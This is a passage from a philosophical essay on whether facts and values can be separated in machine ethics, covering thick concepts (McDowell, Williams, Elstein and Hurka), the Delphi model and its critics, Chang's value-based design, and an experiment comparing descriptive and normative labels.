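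Foot answered that a word can be true of something even if people refuse to use it. Someone who hates the word "prune" and insists on "dried plum" is still eating a prune. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hare needed a case in which Foot's premise was true and her conclusion false, and people's reluctance to say "lewd" or "kraut" doesn't provide one. Hare could instead claim that the condemnation belongs to the word "rude" and not to the thought it expresses. A description would then entitle people to use a word that usually condemns, but it would not entail the condemnation.

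Neither side asked how anyone finds out that Foot's premise is true, but an engineer would have to. If a guest is offended because a woman spoke before he did, she showed a lack of respect only if she owed him her silence, which is a moral question. Foot's premise may therefore contain a hidden value judgment, as defenders of the gap say of Searle's promise. If so, a machine's fact module could not supply the premise without judging how much respect people deserve.

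### The outsider

Foot needed a description that was enough for a word to apply. In 1981 John McDowell asked whether any plain description covers exactly the cases a word like this applies to. He was arguing against Hare and J. L. Mackie, who both denied that there are values in the world for anyone to detect. On their view, people who admire an act are responding to some ordinary feature of it and adding an attitude. McDowell thought this committed them to saying that somebody could, in principle, pick out that feature without having the attitude.

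He asked his readers to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who neither shares the members' admiration for it nor tries to make sense of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "chaste" as the example:

1. If a plain description fixes what "chaste" applies to, someone with no grasp of the point of the word could apply it correctly to new cases.
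2. Nobody with no grasp of its point could do that.
3. So no plain description fixes what "chaste" applies to.

The argument is valid, and nearly all the controversy is about the second premise, which McDowell presents as plausible without proving it. To help judge that premise, suppose the outsider has noticed that the villagers call nuns chaste and adulterers unchaste, and then a widow of seventy remarries a month after her husband's funeral. Somebody who understands what the villagers care about could make a good guess at what they will say of her, but a record of who slept with whom would give an observer very little to go on.

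Bernard Williams took up the argument in 1985 and gave thick concepts their name. He said that concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "seem to express a union of fact and value", and called them both world-guided and action-guiding. Whether an act was treacherous depends on what somebody did, and people can be wrong about it. The fact that an act would be treacherous is usually also a reason not to do it. Davis (2022) points out in *Thick concepts and reasons for action* that the link with reasons needs more explanation than this, because ordinary descriptive concepts can supply reasons too. For example, the fact that a dress is blue is a reason to buy it if blue matches the colours of a friend's wedding.

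Williams qualified McDowell's second premise. In his view, an anthropologist can learn to predict how the villagers will use "chaste" without sharing their values, but she has to grasp the point of the word in imagination. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, finds it unclear what this imaginative grasp is. It is supposed to require less than accepting the villagers' evaluation but more than acquiring a descriptive equivalent of their word, and Williams's allies have not said what would meet both conditions.

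Hilary Putnam similarly concluded that the fact and the value in "cruel" are too entangled to separate. He used examples to show that the descriptive part of the word can't just be "causes deep suffering". Surgeons who operated before there were anaesthetics caused terrible pain, but they were not normally cruel. And a person who debauches a gifted youngster to stop her fulfilling her talent may be extremely cruel even if the youngster never feels any obvious pain.

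### A list for cruelty

McDowell thought the outsider would fail because of what philosophers now call shapelessness. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) describes the shape of a concept as whatever all the things that fall under it have in common. What all animals have in common, for example, is a plain fact about them. If *cruel* is shapeless, cruel acts have no non-evaluative feature in common, not even one that English lacks a word for.

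A table shows the difficulty. It contains both of Putnam's cases and two others.

| Case | Does it cause great pain? | Does someone knowingly cause it? | Does the sufferer beg for it to stop? | Cruel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon with no anaesthetic saws off a crushed leg | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A jailer saws off a prisoner's leg to frighten the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A falling rock crushes a climber's leg | Yes | No | No | No |
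| A man debauches a gifted girl to ruin her talent | No | No | No | Yes |

If a list of facts describes a surgeon and a cruel jailer identically, adding whether each is trying to heal will separate them. But a surgeon who amputates a leg that splints would have saved, because splinting takes all afternoon and he wants to go to dinner, is trying to heal and is still cruel. The list therefore also needs to include whether a gentler treatment would have worked. Now suppose a ninety-year-old patient will die tomorrow without an operation and in two weeks with it. No gentler treatment would give him those two weeks, and he begs the surgeon to leave him alone. Many people would think it cruel to operate. The list could also include how much longer the patient will live, but someone would then have to make a value judgement about how many extra days justify the operation.

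There will always be another column to add. Most philosophers, including McDowell, accept that the evaluative *supervenes* on the non-evaluative, which means that two things cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. But McDowell thought that the added columns might never amount to a pattern that someone could use on the next case, "however long a list we give". The example of the surgeons suggests one reason why. The column that would finally separate the cases is something like "the benefit is worth the pain", and filling it in takes the same judgement that the list was meant to replace. An example with three surgeons does not prove that the list could never be finished, though, and Roberts grants that nobody has a conclusive argument for or against shapelessness.

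She also sets out what its defenders must accept. They must be holists, who hold that a feature that makes one act tactful may make another tactless. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting somebody is impolite, but it may be tactful if he is about to make a blunder. They must also be particularists, who deny that any general principle about what an act must be like to be tactful is both true and useful.

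Roberts's non-reductivists even have to give up one common version of supervenience, on which two acts with the same non-evaluative features of their own must have the same value. Suppose a host changes the subject to the weather. This is tactful if her guest's son has just gone to prison, but tactless if the guest is a farmer who lost his crop to hail that morning, even though she does the same thing in both cases. Non-reductivists can still hold that two whole worlds with the same non-evaluative facts would have the same values. For a machine, this would mean that the column missing from its data might concern almost anything, including events far from the act itself.

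Particularism could help McDonald's case against a split design, but it also casts doubt on his own proposal. Roberts thinks that people who believe thick concepts are shapeless will probably say the same of thin ones like *good*. If they extend this to *right*, nobody could write down useful principles of right action, so a split design would lack its values as well as its facts. But McDonald wants machines to follow the Formula of Humanity, which is itself a general principle. He could reply that applying it takes fresh judgement in every case, though a thorough particularist would doubt that it always holds.

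### Letting the evaluation help

Hare denied the outsider premise. In a 1997 book he imagined a hard-bitten man who does not esteem kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. Hare thought this man could easily predict that others would also apply the word to someone whose qualities were slightly different. Blomberg thinks this misses the point, because Hare assumes that "kind" has a descriptive sense from which the man can extrapolate, and McDowell was asking whether it has one. McDowell had also said that the outsider need not share anyone's admiration. Still, Blomberg admits that both sides rely mostly on intuition. He puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare claims that every thick concept has a purely descriptive part that determines where it applies, while McDowell needs only one exception.

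Simon Blackburn, a later non-cognitivist, could accept the premise. His example is the word "fat" said with a sneer. People who sneer at fat people might not sneer at Pavarotti, because he was so far from contemptible in other ways. The word still has two components, a description (fat) and an attitude (the sneer), but the attitude helps determine whom people apply it to. An outsider who had noticed only that all the victims were fat would wrongly expect people to sneer at Pavarotti. Roberts adds that it must be impossible to list the things that can excuse a fat person. Otherwise, the list would become part of the description and McDowell's argument would apply again.

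Blackburn does not think most thick concepts are like this. He counts *funny* and *gross* as shapeless, but believes *cruel* and *courageous* have a descriptive shape, partly because concepts with one are easier to teach. If he is right, someone could in principle finish the table for cruelty.

Elstein and Hurka (2009) give the fullest reply in *From thick to thin*. They accept that nobody can tell where the important thick concepts apply without making some evaluations, but they deny that this prevents the concepts from being split. McDowell, Williams and Putnam all assumed that in a split concept the description alone determines where the word applies, and the evaluation is added to it. The slur "Kraut" does work this way, but Elstein and Hurka describe two other ways in which description and evaluation can combine.

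In one of them, the description gives only the *kind* of feature that matters. They analyse "distributively just" roughly like this: the distribution is good, and it has some features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. An egalitarian thinks the relevant feature is equality, while somebody else thinks it is that people get what they deserve. These two people share the concept but disagree about which features make a distribution good. Somebody who calls an act of helping a stranger "distributively just" has misunderstood the word, because the act isn't a distribution, but the description does not settle whether equal shares are just. Allan Gibbard gave much the same account of "lewd", whose description mentions limits on sexual display without saying where they are.

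The particularist Jonathan Dancy objected that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka can agree, since the descriptive part of "distributively just" does pick something out by itself, namely all distributions, not only the just ones.

The analysis would also suit *person*. A person might be a being with whatever mental capacities make it wrong to use it merely as a means. Kant, Frankfurt and Peter Singer would then be disagreeing about which capacities those are.

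Elstein and Hurka think that virtue and vice concepts also need an evaluation inside the description. An act is courageous, roughly, if it is good because it involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth more than the evil of their deaths, whereas someone who dies defending a nickel from a robber is foolhardy. Telling these cases apart requires some view of what civilisations and nickels are worth. Similarly, a man who keeps collecting beer mats while the Nazis rise around him is sticking to his project but not showing integrity, because the project isn't important enough.

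This also deals with Putnam's cases. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty involves causing some evil out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. The ordinary surgeon is not indifferent to his patient's pain, but the surgeon who wants his dinner is. The loss of a great talent is an evil, or at least the loss of a great good, so the man who debauches the girl is cruel even if she feels no pain.

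McDowell's argument therefore defeats Hare's version of the two-component view but not the others. Roberts agrees, and she describes a further version that allows even for shapelessness. On that version, a tactful act is good because of some features to do with other people's feelings, but those features follow no pattern from one tactful act to the next. She concludes that a philosopher who maintains that thick concepts cannot be split at all has to say that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling it good. An act could then be tactful and in no way good, which many people will find hard to accept.

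So whether a concept splits is one question, and whether a plain description matches its boundaries is another. The views compare as follows:

| View | What decides whether the word applies | Can someone apply it without evaluating? |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | A description | Yes |
| Blackburn on the sneering "fat" | A description, minus the people whom the attitude spares | No |
| Elstein and Hurka | A partial description, together with judgements of good and bad | Hardly ever |
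| Roberts's non-reductivist | An evaluation of each case | No |

Only Hare's view would let a fact module report that an act was cruel in the same way it reports when the act took place. But Elstein and Hurka's view gives Kim and colleagues a better way to divide the work. The learned system could report that the soldiers stayed in the pass to stop an invasion, expecting to die. The principles would supply the value of the soldiers' lives and of their cities, and the machine would combine these facts and values to conclude that the soldiers were courageous. Learning would supply none of the values, as Kim and colleagues require.

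This has two drawbacks. The fact module could never output "cruel" or "courageous", even when that would be convenient, and the principles would have to rank goods and evils in far more detail than the framework's three tests do. An opponent could also say that this is backwards, because people decide which goals are good by first asking which ones it would take integrity or courage to pursue. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible. They think the Spartans' stand was courageous because Greece was worth preserving, not the other way around.

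### A network in the outsider's place

Neural networks now make it possible to test something like McDowell's imaginary outsider. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that anyone who wants to define thick concepts for a computer has to assume that their descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. A neural network doesn't need a definition. Engineers give it thousands of descriptions of acts that people have labelled "cruel" or "not cruel", adjust it until its answers match the labels, and then test it on new acts. According to Blomberg, Dancy argued in 1998 that such networks show how somebody could master a shapeless concept, and Marcello Guarini later explored the idea in work on how machines might classify moral cases.

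Given a plain description, current language models can often reach the verdict that people would. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), models favoured the better of two versions in a median of 90 per cent of 227 pairs, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained an evaluative word. The test covered only the thin concepts *better* and *worse*, but it is easy to imagine models succeeding with thick concepts too.

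Suppose a network predicts the villagers' use of "chaste" perfectly, including in the widow's case. Learning from labels that carry the villagers' evaluations does not disqualify the network as evidence that the concept can be split, because McDowell's outsider may also watch the villagers use the word, and she could hardly learn it otherwise. But she may not try to make sense of their admiration, so what the network learns from the labels might disqualify it. If it predicts the labels by keeping track of what the villagers care about, such as modesty or loyalty to the dead, it has arguably done what Williams's anthropologist does.

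Whether that counts as grasping the point of "chaste" depends on the account of imaginative grasp that Blomberg found missing. McDowell's defenders need to supply it before seeing the results. Otherwise they could respond to every success by saying that the network must have grasped the point, and no result could count against the premise. If they said in advance what grasping the point requires, and a network without it still predicted the villagers' verdicts on new and varied cases, the premise would be false for "chaste".

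It is less clear that "chaste" would then have a descriptive shape. A trained network is a finite program that works on words or pixels, so "whatever this program labels chaste" is a sort of description, though an unreadable one. If the program matched the villagers' usage in every possible case, a non-evaluative description would cover exactly the same cases as their concept. Roberts's non-reductivist would answer that a vast disjunction of features is not a property that chaste acts share. McDowell allowed that someone might coin a neutral word for the same set of cases, but thought people might be able to learn it only "parasitically", by first mastering the evaluative word. The network's pattern is parasitic in a similar way, since the network learned it from the labels of people who had already mastered "chaste".

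An engineer can ignore the dispute over what counts as a property as long as the network's predictions stay right. But no test covers every case, and a network that has learned the wrong pattern may agree with people until it meets an unusual one. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), several language models rated sentences as morally worse when they contained more grammatical errors, while human ratings showed almost no such connection. Someone who understood moral badness would not judge a kind act worse because the sentence describing it was ungrammatical, so this is some evidence for McDowell's premise. The evidence is weak, because the effect appeared largely in open-source models and was absent from the closed ones, which suggests a fault in particular systems rather than a limit on every outsider.

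The labels are a bigger problem for the hybrid framework than for McDowell's opponents. Elstein and Hurka distinguish what a community takes a thick word to apply to from what the word actually applies to. A network trained on the community's labels predicts what the community takes the word to apply to, but a machine meant to avoid cruelty has to identify the acts that are actually cruel. If the annotators grew up regarding the beating of servants as normal, a network that predicted their labels perfectly would classify such a beating as not cruel. Relying on its classifications would require the same kind of normative premise as imitation does, here that these annotators are good judges of cruelty.

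Such premises are easy to overlook once the labels are in a file. The annotation guide in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) covers both thick and thin moral language, and it lets annotators record how confident they are because the labels depend so much on guessing what a writer meant. A user who sees only the output of a trained system may get no warning of this judgement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a "descriptive masquerade", in which a thick term passes for a plain description. For example, a hiring manager might ask a language model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" could mean the most productive or the best at holding a team together, and choosing between these meanings requires deciding what to value in a colleague. The model applies one meaning and names an applicant, as if the question were purely factual.

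## The case for machines that learn moral judgement whole

A child learns the word "cruel" from examples rather than from a list of the physical features of cruel acts. She pulls the cat's tail, somebody tells her that this is cruel because it hurts him, and after enough cases she can apply the word to acts nobody has discussed with her. If McDowell was right that no plain description picks out the cruel acts, there may be no other way to learn it. Some researchers think machines should also learn moral judgement from people's verdicts on particular cases, without anyone first sorting the facts from the values.

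Researchers in Seattle trained Delphi, a language model, to predict whether people would call an everyday action right or wrong. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for starting from cases. First, rules conflict in real situations. Someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings has to weigh "it's wrong to lie" against "it's wrong to hurt your loved ones", and neither rule settles which matters more. Early AI researchers met a similar difficulty when they tried to write down the rules of intelligence in logic, and machines improved when they learned from examples instead. Second, people have not agreed on the principles of morality, so scientists who chose some for a machine would be imposing their own.

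Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's method to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed presenting moral situations to many people, looking for patterns in their judgements, and stating these as general principles that would also cover new situations. Delphi doesn't state principles. Its patterns exist only as numbers in a neural network, so nobody can read one and object to it. By 1971 Rawls also wanted principles of justice to correct people's judgements, a process of mutual adjustment that he called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues agree, and they regard Delphi as only the half of this process that learns from people.

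### What Delphi learned

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements. Most came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). About 1.5 million are from a dataset of rules of thumb about everyday situations, each with an action and somebody's judgement of it. The rest are from short moral stories, scenarios with clear-cut answers, and social media posts labelled for offensiveness. The researchers used templates to turn all this into questions and answers, then trained a model on them. They chose a model that could already answer common-sense questions, because it takes some knowledge of electricity to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch a socket with a coin.

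A few words of context can change Delphi's answer:

| Situation | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Speaking loudly in a library | It's rude |
| Speaking loudly in a library because it's on fire | It's okay |
| Speaking loudly in a library because you lied to others that it's on fire | It's rude |

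Nobody wrote a rule about bears or libraries to produce these answers. The last answer is a little off, because "rude" is too mild a word for someone who may have started a stampede.

Delphi gave answers that crowdworkers considered correct on 92.8 per cent of 1,000 examples that the researchers had held back from training. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent and GPT-4, which dates from 2023, scored 79.5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict moral judgements. But the comparison favours Delphi, because its training data and the test came from the same collection of judgements. When the researchers put some examples in GPT-3's prompt, its score rose to 82.8 per cent. Much of its deficit may therefore have come from a prompt that didn't make clear what sort of answer they wanted.

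They also wrote 259 situations to test the effect of added context. The context always moved Delphi's answers in the same direction as people's. When the size of the change had to match as well, agreement fell to 74.5 per cent.

The public found stranger results after Delphi went online in October 2021. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked about killing one person to save 100 others, and Delphi approved. When he changed the number to 101, it disapproved. According to Carnegie Council, Delphi said that spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents was okay but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Users could also easily get racist and sexist answers. Somebody who understood why the number of lives saved matters would not change their mind because of one extra survivor, so a high average score can hide a poor grasp of the reasons behind the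 verdicts.

Jiang and colleagues measured some of the bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but with 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. Changing the wording to "should have the right" reduced the overall figure to 0.2 per cent. "Have the right" can mean either that a society grants people something or that it owes it to them, and Delphi's answers may have reflected the first meaning, learned from its data. If so, Delphi, which was trained without any division between facts and values, still needed clearer wording to distinguish them.

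Delphi's knowledge of customs was also patchy. It labelled greeting somebody with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where many people find it offensive.

### When a prediction becomes a verdict

Jiang and colleagues first presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that it is really an inconsistent model of normative ethics. A sociologist could use the same judgements to report what some Americans think, but Delphi outputs "It's wrong", which tells people what they ought not to do.

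The change matters because a survey of moral opinion should include conflicting views, the more varied the better, but a system that has to give one verdict can't keep them all. Talat and colleagues compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the truth. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that could be checked. Moral opinions can't be checked this way, and a majority can be prejudiced, as majorities in some parts of Europe are against Roma people.

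Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy", because the machine relies on majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to argue back. Slavery ended partly because people disputed what most of their neighbours accepted, and a model that averaged those neighbours' opinions would have produced verdicts in favour of the slaveholders. It is also unclear who would be responsible for Delphi's mistakes. Each crowdworker can defend her own judgements, but she does not control the new verdicts that engineers produce by combining them with everyone else's.

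Some of Delphi's judgements are not moral. Its answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sound health advice, but the drinker has done nothing wrong. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included many kinds of social norm because some psychologists deny that there is a coherent line between morality and convention. That is a fair reason to include table manners but a weaker one to include allergies.

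Delphi's designers responded to the charge that it turns opinion into verdicts mainly by saying that they built it to predict people's judgements, not to state moral truths. In 2025 they specified that these were US participants' judgements, and added that publishing the data did not mean endorsing it. The website also warned visitors not to treat the answers as advice.

This reply answers the logical objection, but only by giving up the claim that Delphi makes moral judgements. If "It's wrong" is short for "Most of these crowdworkers would call it wrong", Delphi's output is a factual claim about opinion, with no inference from "is" to "ought". Delphi is then the kind of learned system that Kim and colleagues would allow in a hybrid design, and somebody would still have to supply a principle about when to act on the crowdworkers' opinions. Anyone who wants a machine to learn moral judgement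 itself has to defend its verdicts as moral claims, not as reports of opinion.

Talat and colleagues would rather not build such machines. They point out that seat belts save lives without any grasp of ethics, and think engineers can make AI safer in the same direct way. That is good advice for many products, but it would not help the machine on the hospital ward, which must distinguish cruelty from physiotherapy before it can report a cruel nurse to a supervisor.

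### Instructions in ordinary moral language

Jiang and colleagues also argued in 2021 that AI, at least at the time, could not follow abstract directives. Developers now use such directives to shape their language models. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is a long document in plain prose that the company uses in training. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains what matters and why, and leaves the weighing to the model's judgement. This is closer than Delphi's training to how people teach children, who get reasons along with verdicts.

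In the constitution, Anthropic uses "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they ordinarily mean, without defining them, and leaves open whether they refer to objective facts, depend on culture, or do something else. It asks Claude to treat moral questions with the humility appropriate to unsolved scientific ones, to spread its confidence over rival theories, and to count intuitions as evidence even when no theory explains them. Kim and colleagues distrusted intuitions and wanted all the normative content to come from principles, whereas Anthropic lets some of it come from intuitions.

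The company still wants Claude to say plainly when the evidence is clear, even if some people will not like it. But when reasonable people disagree because their values differ, as they do about abortion, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral words and keep its opinion to itself. OpenAI made a similar distinction in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The models were to explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives on most moral questions without taking a side, but to state clearly that atrocities such as slavery and genocide are wrong.

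A developer can teach a model moral concepts whole and still need the fact/value distinction when the model produces answers. To describe a dispute in neutral words, the model has to identify which words carry an evaluation. It also has to distinguish settled moral questions from open ones, and whether a question is settled doesn't depend simply on how many people disagree. An observer at the Pennsylvania convention of 1838, for example, might have classed black men's right to vote as a matter on which reasonable people differed.

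### Chang's proposal to put values in

Delphi's inputs are mostly descriptions of situations, and people's values enter through the answers it learns to give. In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that the inputs should be evaluative as well. She thinks designers go wrong by giving machines a non-evaluative stand-in for what the designers value. King Midas, for example, wanted happiness and his daughter's love but asked for gold. An American health-care algorithm was supposed to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. It missed more than half of the black patients it should have found, because black people tended to get the same care only when they were much sicker.

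Chang argues that even a better stand-in would not fix this, because what matters changes from one situation to another and no stand-in will work across a wide range of circumstances. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports her conclusion that current designs guarantee misalignment in the long term, however impressive their early results. She also finds people's preferences inadequate, since a narcissist can be perfectly consistent in what he wants. She criticises principles too, because one like "Keep your promises" does not settle whether to keep a promise at the cost of your life, and working that out requires thinking about the values at stake. The same criticism would apply to Kim and colleagues' principles.

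Suppose a widget factory is hiring. Chang's machine would process evaluative facts, such as that Arun is a productive worker, instead of stand-ins such as where each applicant went to school. It could get these facts from people who are good judges of workers, or infer them from ordinary evidence, such as his colleagues' complaints online that he is always working and never comes out to karaoke. Chang allows this use of stand-ins because they only help to establish the evaluative fact, and the machine then bases its decision on that fact.

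But this doesn't remove the problem, because choosing the reliable or expert judges Chang asks for requires the same kind of premise that Kim and colleagues demand from anyone who learns from ethicists. Her proposal would at least make engineers ask openly who is a good judge of productivity, whereas "predicted cost" looks like a measurement that needs no defence.

Chang would also build a separate, small model for each group of choices in which the same values matter, because the qualities that make a good factory hire differ from those that make a good philosophy professor.

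Even then, some choices would remain for people. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) explains that Chang denies that values are like lengths, where one of any two is greater or they are equal. Suppose Arun is more productive than Bing, who is more creative and better in a team. Neither is the better candidate overall, but they aren't equally good either, because then any small improvement in one of them would make that person the better candidate, and it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". Her machine would label the choice as hard and send it to the hiring committee. If the committee commits itself to productivity, the machine gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later applicants.

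Even a machine that could predict the committee's decision perfectly would still have to consult the committee. In Chang's view, the committee's commitment creates a reason to prefer Arun, and that reason doesn't exist until the commitment is made. People who doubt that commitments can create reasons could treat hard choices as cases of uncertainty or vagueness, and might still want the machine to flag them. Chang admits that building such a system is very difficult, and that in some fields it would consult people too often to be of much use.

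### Whether a machine can have moral judgement

Joris Graff, in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), doubts that either rules or examples can give a machine full moral competence. He draws on McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum, who all owe something to Aristotle. They hold that a competent person has *moral sensitivity*, a practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how, and that nobody can write this skill down as a set of rules. A machine with fixed rules is too rigid to have it. A machine that learns from examples may continue them in the wrong way, because any set of examples fits many patterns. People mostly avoid this mistake because they share a way of life, including needs and reactions, that makes some continuations seem natural and others absurd.

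Delphi's answer about the 101st survivor is the kind of mistake we would expect if Graff is right, but his argument does not show how common such mistakes must be. Language models learn from an enormous record of human life, and whether learning from that record can replace taking part in human life is partly an empirical question. Graff allows that artificial moral agents may be feasible in limited areas of public morality, where sensitivity matters less.

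Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises an objection that better predictions would not answer. He imagines that Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors do all they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health, but if they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces a panel of ethicists' advice with astounding accuracy, does what it recommends, and sleeps easily. Most people would find this shallow, yet they would not mind Brian using an app to work out compound interest or Charles following a mechanic's advice about his engine.

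Sparrow explains the difference with Raimond Gaita's idea that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but only Adam can make his own decision. If Adam comes to regret it, he cannot console himself that he used the best app available. He may still ask for advice, and the most valuable will come from somebody who has faced a similar choice. That person's advice has authority partly because of what they have lived through, and a machine has no such experience.

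This is persuasive about Adam, but he would be almost as shallow if he obeyed a real panel of ethicists without thinking. The fault seems to lie in how he uses the advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Sparrow also grants that anyone can usefully explain a theory or suggest another way of seeing a dilemma, and a machine could presumably do that too. His argument counts against letting a machine make people's moral decisions for them. It is less troubling for a machine that must avoid cruelty while doing some other job, where the question is whether it recognises cruelty reliably. If the argument succeeds, it counts equally against machines with principles, as Sparrow intends.

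### What could justify a learned verdict

Separatists object that even a machine with excellent moral judgement could not justify its verdicts. Delphi's "It's wrong" comes with no premise to examine, and its agreement with crowdworkers shows only that they would have given the same answer.

A high score on a test of ethics does not bridge the gap between fact and value. Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that a benchmark needs correct answers to mark against, so a benchmark for ethics assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They prefer to talk about values, because then people have to ask whose values a test measures. Their criticism applies to Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent if somebody cites it as evidence of good moral judgement, but not if it is used only to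 measure how well Delphi predicts crowdworkers' judgements. Jiang and colleagues were more candid about the human rights test, since they stated their assumption that every group should have every right. That assumption is a principle that did not come from the crowdworkers, though one needn't be a realist to adopt it.

Defenders of learning can answer that people's principles also need support, and that some of it comes from verdicts on cases. Most of us are surer that slavery is wrong than of any theory that explains why. On Rawls's later view, a judgement is justified when it fits with the rest of our beliefs after we have corrected our principles and verdicts in light of each other. A machine's verdicts could be part of that process.

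Jiang and colleagues built a small version of this, called Delphi-Hybrid. It breaks a situation such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts and gets Delphi's verdict on each part and on paraphrases of the whole. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules, including one against killing, drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It then looks for logical conflicts among these judgements and finds the most consistent way to resolve them. People can inspect the resulting diagram to see which judgements the system discarded.

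Kim and colleagues would welcome Delphi-Hybrid's explicit rules but not how it uses them, because a rule contributes only one judgement among several, and the learned verdicts can outweigh it. A defender of reflective equilibrium would want that, since the rule might be mistaken. But the system resolves conflicts by consistency alone, and a consistent set of judgements can be prejudiced, so people still have to decide which verdicts should be included.

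## Whether factual inputs can be collected without value judgements

The dispute over separating facts from values has relied mostly on arguments and imagined cases, but researchers can test part of it by experiment. If the separation works, asking people whether a dog is large and then applying the rule "No large dogs" should give the same result as asking them whether the dog breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods often give different results.

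### Dogs, dinners and dress codes

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote four rules based on real ones. Each rule listed three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them. They collected 2,000 photographs or online comments for each rule and recruited two groups of people to label them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The descriptive group answered only whether each feature was present and did not know there was a rule. The researchers worked out from these answers whether the item broke the rule. The normative group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified the decision. Twenty people from each group labelled every item.

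| Dataset | What breaks the rule | How many more violations the descriptive labels produced, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (a dress code) | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 percentage points |
| Meal (school food) | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet (dogs in flats) | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
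| Comment (an online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

In all four datasets, people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, but the size of the effect varied a great deal. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 37.8 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. Among meals with at least 20 per cent disagreement within the descriptive group, the figure was 63.3 per cent.

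Part of the gap could have come from how the researchers combined the answers. Somebody who is unsure about all three features has three chances to say yes, and a single yes counts as a violation. But the normative group also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so this can't be the whole explanation. The rule may also have given people useful context, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not for a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group what the labels were for, such as judging whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, without giving them the rule, but this group's labels still differed from the normative ones. The gap also remained when the researchers asked about "compliance" instead of "violation", and when they changed the order of the questions.

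The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on the normative group's verdicts about new items. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and found too many violations, because the people who supplied those labels had done the same. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

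Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgement is "a holistic process" that doesn't divide neatly into predicting facts and applying a rule. That would support McDonald, but they also suggest a simpler explanation. Wrongly calling a dog large is only a factual error, whereas wrongly calling it a violation could harm its owner, so people give the dog the benefit of the doubt. If this fully explains why the two kinds of judgement differ, normative judgement does divide into the facts, the consequences of getting them wrong, and a rule.

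The experiment could not show which explanation is right because it did not vary how serious each kind of mistake would be. If the rule banned peanuts from the meals of a child with a severe allergy, missing a peanut would be much worse than wrongly rejecting a meal. People judging that rule should then find *more* violations than people listing ingredients, if the simpler explanation is right. Balagopalan and colleagues left allergens out because judging them might require specialist knowledge.

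The researchers also treat the normative group's answers as correct, because they aim to reproduce human judgement. Kim and colleagues would not accept that standard without an argument. A landlord who wrote "No large dogs" might say that the descriptive group had applied his rule properly and the normative group had been too lenient. The gap between the two groups may also be smaller for ordinary photographs and comments, because the researchers chose items in which at least one of the features was arguably present.

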